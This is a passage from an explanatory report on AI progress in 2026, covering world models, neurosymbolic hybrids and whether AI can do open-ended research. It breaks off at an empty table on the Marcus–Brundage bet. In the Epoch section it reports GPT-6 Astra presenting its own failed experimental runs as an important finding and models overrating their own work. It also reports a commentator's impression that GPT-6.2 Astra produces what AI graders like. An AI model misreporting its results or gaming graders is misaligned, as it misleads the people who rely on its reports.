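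V-JEPA 2 also did better than Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. On the same graphics chip, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, so picking up an object and moving it would have taken more than an hour. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many possibilities at each step. Predicting summaries takes much less computation than predicting pixels, but 16 seconds per action is still very slow for a kitchen robot.

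Results on tests of intuitive physics are less favourable. One kind of test pairs a video of a possible event with a video of an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model that understands the scene should make larger prediction errors on the impossible video. Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first V-JEPA got 98% of such pairs right on IntPhys, a test with simple scenes. On IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes, Florian Bordes and colleagues found that most models performed close to chance, while people were almost perfect. Another test uses pairs of nearly identical videos with the same question but different answers, and gives credit only if both answers are right. V-JEPA 2, connected to a language model, scored 44.5%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 93% for people.

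The V-JEPA line continued in 2026 with V-JEPA 2.1, which is meant to describe each part of a scene in more detail, and *LeVJEPA* (2026), which is meant to make training on video simpler and more efficient. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that a second preprint from LeCun's circle, posted within days of the LeJEPA proof, found that current world models were still brittle.

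### Models that generate worlds

Other developers think a world model should produce a world that people can see and explore. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, presented in 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through in real time for a few minutes. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, specialises in three-dimensional scenes. Li writes that world models "learn the statistical structure of space and time", according to O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. LeCun uses the term more narrowly, for a model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

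A generated video can look right without being useful for planning. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a test that gives a generative model the first frame and the actions from a real robot recording, then compares the model's video with the recording. In one case, a robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the model generated a video of the gripper lifting the fruit. All seven models tested routinely made this kind of mistake. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object the arm was handling.

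The likely reason is that most recordings in the training data show successful grasps. A model can then reduce its error by learning that objects move with a closing gripper, whether or not the gripper is touching them. As with the copying network, the training data hardly distinguish the right rule from a simpler one. Longer sequences made things worse. The score of Cosmos 3 fell from 54 over the first 30 seconds to 27 over complete recordings. GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 74 to 63, so the weakness isn't inherent in generating video.

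Learning from sequences of words can leave a similar gap. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had learned which turns usually follow each other without learning a reliable map. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in the same article, says it is still unclear what a world model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

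### House cats, robots and cars

LeCun said in July 2026 that no robot matches a house cat. A cat in an unfamiliar home can find its way around, judge a jump to a shelf and adjust if the shelf wobbles.

The evidence on new places and objects mostly supports him. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) tested several models on a real robot arm. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which builds on a model trained on images and text and produces movements. The company Physical Intelligence had designed it to work in homes it had never seen. π0.5 picked up a banana in about half of ten attempts, as did VLA-JEPA, which adds a JEPA-style world model. Neither could reliably handle peaches. When π0.5 missed an object, it didn't open the gripper and try again, because its robot training data contained no examples of a second attempt. VLA-JEPA did try again, which its developers attribute to the videos of people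 in its training data.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that poor generalization was the biggest bottleneck for robots, as Wenhui Bao reported in *Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun join in* (2026).

Driverless cars are the best counterexample, because driving through traffic is a physical task no cat can do. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. But the cars rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensors and far more practice than a person needs. Waymo announced in January 2020 that its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads. A teenager who learns in 20 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour covers 600 miles, so the fleet had driven over 30,000 times as far before the service opened. Waymo's system is competent at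 this one task in the areas it serves, which makes it a very good narrow system by the definitions at the start, while LeCun's comparison was about general physical ability.

The comparison with a cat also doesn't favour one kind of AI over another. Robots based on JEPAs don't match a cat either.

### Video, language or both

The strongest robot results so far come from combining video models with language-based systems. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added features from V-JEPA 2 to vision-language-action models, which raised a basic model's success rate by 7.4% on one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a yellow bowl on a plate, the combined model did better than the original after training on only a fifth as many recordings. Video evidently contains something useful that these models hadn't learned from images and text. This supports adding video to language-based systems, but LeCun's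 advice to stop working on language models goes much further.

The companies that could provide better evidence have published little of it. In June 2026, AMI Labs had about a dozen people, no product and a research plan spanning years, according to Tech Times. It publishes some of its research and contributed to the October paper on representations, but that paper contains no robot experiments. A polished demonstration of a robot or a generated world is hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many attempts failed.

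A fair comparison would use three systems with the same robot, the same amount of robot practice and similar amounts of computation. One would learn mainly from video, another mainly from text and still images, and the third from all of these. After training ended, people outside the companies would choose the homes, objects and tasks, including tasks people rarely describe in writing, such as folding a fitted sheet or opening a stuck drawer. They would count every attempt and record how much help each system needed.

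If the system trained mainly on video clearly beat the language-based one, LeCun would be right that text leaves out something essential about the physical world. If it also beat the combined system, or matched it at much lower cost, there would be a good case for building AI around world models instead of language models. A win for the combined system would support adding video to existing models. If the language-based system did as well as the other two, the amount a child sees in its first four years would no longer be much of an argument against learning from text.

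## Are the leading systems already hybrids?

Many leading AI systems now combine neural networks with symbols. Language models write programs and run them, and DeepMind's systems for Olympiad mathematics pair a network with software that applies exact rules. Marcus and other critics of pure deep learning see this as vindication. But networks increasingly write the symbols themselves, which suggests that a general learning method can produce them without a special component.

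In 2025 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, asked its members whether neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority said no, and most thought it would also take a lot of symbolic AI.

### Four ways to combine networks and symbols

The computer scientist Henry Kautz divides hybrids into six types according to how the two parts fit together. In simplified form, these arrangements matter most for the leading systems:

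| Arrangement | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A network guides a search | Software explores exact steps, and the network suggests which to try | AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof |
| A network calls a program | The network writes code or a query, ordinary software runs it, and the network reads the result | a language model with Python |
| Logic shapes the training | Training penalises answers that conflict with written rules | DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks |
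| A network writes its own symbols | The network makes up a notation and uses it while reasoning | GPT-6 Astra's notes |

As an example of calling a program, Belle and Marcus describe asking ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. The early model could get this wrong, but an extension turned the question into an exact query for the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

Program synthesis looks for a program that fits a set of examples. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and scored 43%, according to ARC Prize. The model generates the programs, and running them on the example grids shows whether they give the right answers.

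### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry proofs depend on a point that isn't in the original diagram. AlphaGeometry uses a language model to propose such points and a deduction engine to work out what follows from them. Suppose a triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. If its rules compare two separate triangles, it is stuck, because there is only one.
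2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two triangles, ABD and ACD. Their three pairs of sides are equal, so the triangles are identical in shape and size, and the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine still can't reach the goal, the model proposes another point and the cycle repeats. The model may suggest a useless point, but it can't put a false step into the proof, because the engine derives every step.

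At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system added a point E that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created several pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof.

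Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the system solves 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor. Its formal language can express only 88% of the problems, and it solves about 95% of those. The 12% that the language cannot express account for three-quarters of the system's failures.

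Simple rules for choosing new points turned out to be able to replace the network. HAGeo, described in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), tries midpoints, reflections, intersections and the feet of perpendiculars, and favours those that also lie on another line or circle. The midpoint of AB always lies on AB, which is no help, but if it also lies on a circle through other points in the diagram, it is probably useful. HAGeo also adds some random points. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that this method, too, reaches gold-medal level. AlphaGeometry's developers had tested cruder rules, which solved only 18 of 30 Olympiad problems. In this field, the deduction engine seems to matter more than the network.

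### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which handles other kinds of mathematics, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, for example, it might start by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m. It then has to show that 2k + 2m is twice some whole number, so it proposes k + m, and simple algebra completes the proof. Many other steps are possible at each point. The network predicts which are promising, the search follows them, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. Whenever AlphaProof finds a complete proof, training makes similar steps more likely.

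To get enough practice problems, Google DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Translation errors matter less in practice problems than in an exam, because a mistranslated problem is usually still something to prove or disprove.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. During the contest, it generated variations of the problems and trained on them until it found full solutions. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

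A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard within the normal time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Solving Olympiad problems therefore doesn't require a proof checker, although one may have helped in training. Outsiders often can't tell what part a proof checker played in more recent results. When OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had not explained how it used Lean. The system was a hybrid if the model kept revising its proofs in response to errors Lean found, but not if the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean only checked it afterwards.

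### Learning to read digits from sums

Logic can also guide a network while it learns. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks, is a good example. Suppose a network sees two pictures of handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum. Nobody says which digits the pictures show. The programmer writes down the rule for addition, and the network gives each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a particular sum s is then

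P(s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all pairs of digits with a + b = s

and training reduces

loss = −log P(correct sum)

Suppose the label is 3. The network gives the first picture a 60% chance of being 1, 30% of being 2 and 10% of being 7. It gives the second a 20% chance of being 1, 50% of being 2 and 30% of being 7. Two combinations fit the label:

1 + 2: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

2 + 1: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

P(3) is therefore 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Given the label, the chance that the first digit is 1 rises from 60% to 0.30 / 0.36 = 83%, and training moves the network's estimate in that direction. Over many examples, the network can learn to read digits without a label for any of them. The rule for addition also works for combinations missing from the training data, because the program states it with variables. Marcus found that his copying networks lacked this ability.

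Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. A statement such as "this is a 1" gets a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible overall.

Built-in logic can greatly reduce the training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who developed such systems at MIT, described to Scientific American a task that involves answering questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A hybrid, in which a network recognised the objects and a symbolic program worked out the relations, needed a tenth as many, and it still reached 92% with a hundredth of the examples.

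### What makes hybrids difficult

One difficulty, known as the symbol grounding problem, is tying symbols to what they are supposed to represent. If every training pair in the digit example contains one 0 and one 1, a network that reads each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0 still gets every sum right, because 1 + 0 equals 0 + 1. Given two pictures of a 1, it will answer 0 instead of 2. A few pairs of zeros in the training data would prevent this mistake, but such ambiguities are much harder to spot in a realistic task. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that networks can learn concepts different from the intended ones and don't always follow the rules used in training.

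Exact calculation can also require a lot of computation. Two pictures of digits have 100 possible readings, but two four-digit numbers, which take eight pictures, have 100 million. For addition, a program can avoid listing them all by working through one column at a time and keeping track of the carry. Many other sets of rules have no such structure, so engineers have to use approximations.

Translating a messy problem into formal terms can also introduce errors. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the creator of the common-sense database CYC, asked GPT-3 to express a question in CYC's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's translation looked right at first but implied that the date was touching the object. Current models are much better at writing formal language, but a proof checker still can't detect this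 kind of mistake, because it can establish that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what the person intended.

It is also unclear where the symbols should come from. People wrote most of CYC's more than 25 million statements, but everyday generalizations have exceptions, such as parents who don't love their children. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who uses symbols where they help, calls CYC's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". The alternative is to extract rules from a trained network. For example, a network that has learned to compare towers of blocks could yield the rule that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, which could then apply to numbers of any size. d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, calls this step the field's main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for a whole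 large language model. He suggests extracting rules from small parts of a network as it learns, reasoning with them and then training further. Mao hopes that systems will eventually invent their own symbols.

### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Sutton said in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in line with his bitter lesson. This objection is strong against CYC but weaker against AlphaProof. Lean contains the rules for a valid proof, but AlphaProof learns how to find proofs through search and practice, the two methods Sutton recommends.

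LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, since strict rules don't provide the smooth measure of error that training needs. DeepProbLog avoids this problem by turning the rule into a probability, which changes smoothly. AlphaProof uses a completed proof as a reward. Neural networks can therefore work with strict rules, but DeepProbLog has to evaluate many combinations and AlphaProof has to make many attempts.

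### Astra's notes

While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, the network GPT-6 Astra invented a compact symbolic notation for what it had learned. In one game, it planned a series of changes to two mechanisms by writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the mechanisms' colours. Another note, "9−=(39,4)", recorded which cell of the screen held a particular control. In a different game, it recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It describes them as an improvised algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language.

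In these runs, Astra had no separate program to interpret the notation, so the network both wrote the notation and worked out what followed from it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and it built a different set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened.

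In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and manipulated symbolic world models, after he had campaigned for them for almost a decade. But he called his response very tentative and said the key question was how robust this ability was. OpenAI had also revealed little about how the system worked. In a 2026 interview summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued more broadly that the big AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling would be enough.

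The opposite reading is that Astra did what Sutton recommends, as a general learner that discovered a useful symbolic representation nobody had built in. An earlier model's behaviour gives this some support. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a complete record of its moves and the ability to run Python, but did not ask it to model the games. In a maze game with two blocks that move together, the model wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move, extended the program when later levels added switches, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It got full marks in all five attempts, while the same model without the record averaged 34.2%.

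"Unaided" is an exaggeration, though, because these models learned from vast amounts of human code and mathematics and didn't have to invent the idea of a variable. Astra's notes also don't show how the network calculates internally, just as a shopper's written list uses symbols but doesn't show how the shopper's brain works.

Both readings can be partly right. Marcus was right that explicit symbols are very useful for this kind of problem, and his 2020 proposal included building running models of a situation from experience. But it also called for architectures with built-in operations on variables and a large store of existing knowledge. Astra may have needed neither, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

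### A system without a neural network

Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried the reverse experiment and left out the neural network. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), presents AlexNot, a symbolic program for the ARC-AGI puzzles. AlexNot looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids. If the answer to a puzzle is always the colour of the largest shape, that rule is much shorter than a list of the right answer for each example, and it also works on a new grid. AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, varying promising candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on concepts almost everyone has, guide the search.

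AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The best entry in the 2025 competition, the neural system NVARC, scored 24% on a different, secret set at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper per puzzle. Combined, the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests they solve somewhat different puzzles, although this score isn't exactly comparable with NVARC's 24% because the puzzles were not the same.

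Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and the 2026 competition results support them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. In Frieder's system, several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. This is also program synthesis, but a large neural network, rather than a set of hand-written detectors, proposes the programs. The difference between 13% and 87% is a good indication of how much a trained network can contribute to such a search, though Frieder credits many separate design choices and the entry used far more computation than AlexNot.

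### Is a model with Python a hybrid?

Part of the dispute is only about how to define a hybrid. Kautz's broadest type includes any network that takes in and produces symbols, which would make every language model a hybrid. d'Avila Garcez rejects this but counts a model as part of a neurosymbolic system if a computer runs the code it writes. By that standard, Astra was part of a hybrid in the PRO-LONG harness but presumably not in the runs where it only wrote notes to itself. Belle and Marcus mention a debate about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic program, but leave it open. They also see AlphaFold as very much in the spirit of the neurosymbolic approach, because its design includes geometric constraints. Under a definition this broad, nearly every successful system is a hybrid, so engineers can no longer use the label to decide what to build.

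The real disagreement is over whether engineers should build in a special component for rules and variables or give a general network ordinary tools and let it learn when to use them. Experiments can help decide between these options.

The simplest is to take the tools away. Fox and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In every case the model had a complete record of its moves:

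| What the model could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the record | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

Running Python code made the biggest difference to GPT-5.5's score, much more than keeping notes. Erasing the model's own files after every call lowered the score by half a point, or by four points if the model had no automatic record. Astra later scored 99.9% on the hidden games without running any code, so the need for outside programs may shrink as models improve. If this pattern held across several generations of models in the same harness, it would be evidence against the view that networks will always need symbolic help.

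Researchers could test the notation by making Astra write its notes in ordinary sentences, with enough space for the same information. If its score stayed the same, the notation was only an abbreviation. A rough comparison already exists for ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 Jeremy Berman used a language model to evolve instructions in plain English and scored 29.4%, while Eric Pang used one to evolve Python programs and scored 26%, at about an eighth of the cost, according to ARC Prize. Researchers could also secretly change one symbol in Astra's notes, such as the length of a mechanism, and see whether its next moves changed to match. If they didn't, Astra was not using the notes to choose its moves.

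The most direct test would be to train two networks on the same data with the same amount of computation, one of them with a built-in component for rules and variables, and compare them on new kinds of problem. Researchers would have to repeat this with networks of several sizes. An advantage that lasted as the networks grew would support Marcus's design. If the ordinary network caught up, Sutton would be right that the extra component helped only temporarily.

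## Does success on checkable problems carry over to open-ended work?

AI systems have made their most impressive progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, a computer can run thousands of tests on a program or verify every step of a formal proof. But it can't check whether a scientific question deserves two years of work, or whether a company should enter a new market. People make these choices by judgement and often disagree, and it can take years to find out who was right. By most definitions, a system that was excellent at proofs but poor at such choices would not be an AGI.

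The difference between checkable and open-ended work matters for training because reinforcement learning needs scores. A proof checker provides them cheaply, but developers need experts or another model to score a research plan. Experts are slow and expensive, and a model may reward plans that merely look good. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong contributor frmsaul (2026) calls work with an easily verified numerical result "number-go-up tasks" and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

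### Three famous problems

The strongest checkable results of 2026 are in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, but the model proved that some can. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

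Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, written in Lean through Anthropic's Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

OpenAI's result on fluid flow, published on September 8, gives the clearest picture of how such a system works. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

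∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate it in a small space. The viscosity term spreads the motion out again. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen:

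dy/dt = y², starting from y = 1, has the solution y = 1/(1 − t)

The faster y grows, the faster its growth accelerates. The value of y is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1. A simulation can't settle whether speeds in a real fluid become infinite, because it can show only that they get very large.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report *Why would you ruin your career?* That is roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. The agents proved that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force, which the Millennium Prize rules allow, and a computer checked the proof. They could work at this scale because nobody had to read their failed attempts.

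The origin of the key idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force. The dispute matters here because recognising a promising method is one of the least checkable parts of mathematics. People had also chosen and exactly stated all three problems long before. The proofs therefore establish that AI can do deep and original work on a well-posed question, but they give little evidence about whether it can find such questions.

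### Measuring research taste

Two August 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme make a useful comparison because both examine AI safety research and only the grading differs.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used benchmarks to grade AI agents' attempts to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

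*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

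Guessing gives 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs a guesser will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed.

The weakness appears in different places in other tests. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read the literature of four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests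 that the unusual ideas were mostly bad rather than opportunities that people had missed.

In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found almost the reverse. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two findings are compatible if models can tell which topics are popular but not which are important. The two papers still disagree about how good models are at planning a study, and *TasteVal* (2026) supports Hall and Myers on this point. In its eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments better than the baseline set by 24 human experts. "Research taste" is evidently several abilities, and models are already very good at the ones closest to an experiment with a measurable result.

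### Six days with an open question

Judging proposals is only a small part of research, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble data it can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

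They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the human authors' first attempts.

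The agents struggled to judge what their results meant. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether those ideas would work. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

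The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, and were surprised by how diligently the agents gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

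The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, and no human team attempted the same questions in six days. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one experiment with different software. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the study is better evidence of which skills lag than of how far they lag now.

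### Automating a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on work its own employees do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for each of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

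As they explain, this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements the models meet may be the easy ones. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. In another, Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

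A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Although GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, Astra again averaged 65% while Fable reached 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

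Epoch's choice of tasks makes total failure somewhat more likely. When Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts, Epoch started using AI for that job and removed it from the test. The rise from 65% to 82% between two versions of Claude is more informative because it shows that performance on open-ended work can improve quickly. The OpenAI model's unchanged score shows that not every new release brings an improvement.

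### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that change. They doubt forecasts of explosive progress that assume AI will soon automate AI research. They argue that most tests of that assumption use tasks with easily verified results.

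Kapoor and colleagues are right that there is a gap between checkable and open-ended work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly describes AI research agents as closer to "engineering optimizers" than to autonomous researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch. There is less evidence that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues rely here on the six-day study, which all three of them helped to write, and a single study can't establish a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. It found that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure, so some open-ended progress may be going unnoticed.

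In September, however, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that is accurate, Claude already does much more than solve isolated problems. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch found that models overrate their own work. Much AI research also consists of raising a measurable score, so Claude could lead a quarter of it without being good at choosing what to study.

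Users notice a similar imbalance. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader would like. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect this pattern if developers had trained the model heavily against automatic graders.

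### Could judgement become trainable?

The optimistic reply is that judgement is one more skill for which developers haven't yet found a good grader. Kirgis and colleagues themselves say a reliable judge of research could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected both of the agents' papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Such a reviewer would be useless for training because it would give every attempt the same score.

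Combining many unreliable judges can improve accuracy in principle. If each judge picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of one model would not make their mistakes independently, so their majority might still be right only about 60% of the time. A model trained on their verdicts would also learn to produce whatever they rate too highly.

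Using real outcomes as the grader avoids this. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collected records of agents at work and looked for points where the agent could have gone in either of two directions. The later part of each record shows which direction was better, so a model can practise choosing before it sees the result. The paper found that this kind of judgement could be passed from one model to another, and that better judgement made agents more successful at their tasks.

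This is good evidence that some judgement is trainable. But these choices prove right or wrong within a single task. It may take a decade to find out whether a research question was a good choice, and the history of science provides far fewer examples than a computer can generate in an afternoon. Developers can therefore probably train short-term judgement first, and long-term judgement will depend on how well that training carries over.

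### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that covers both checkable and open-ended work. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by that date. Both agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus staked $2,000 for charity and Brundage $20,000, so the bet makes sense for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

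A panel of judges will decide. The tasks must be feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work each, and ten completely separate systems would not count. The standings below are therefore estimates:

| Task | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
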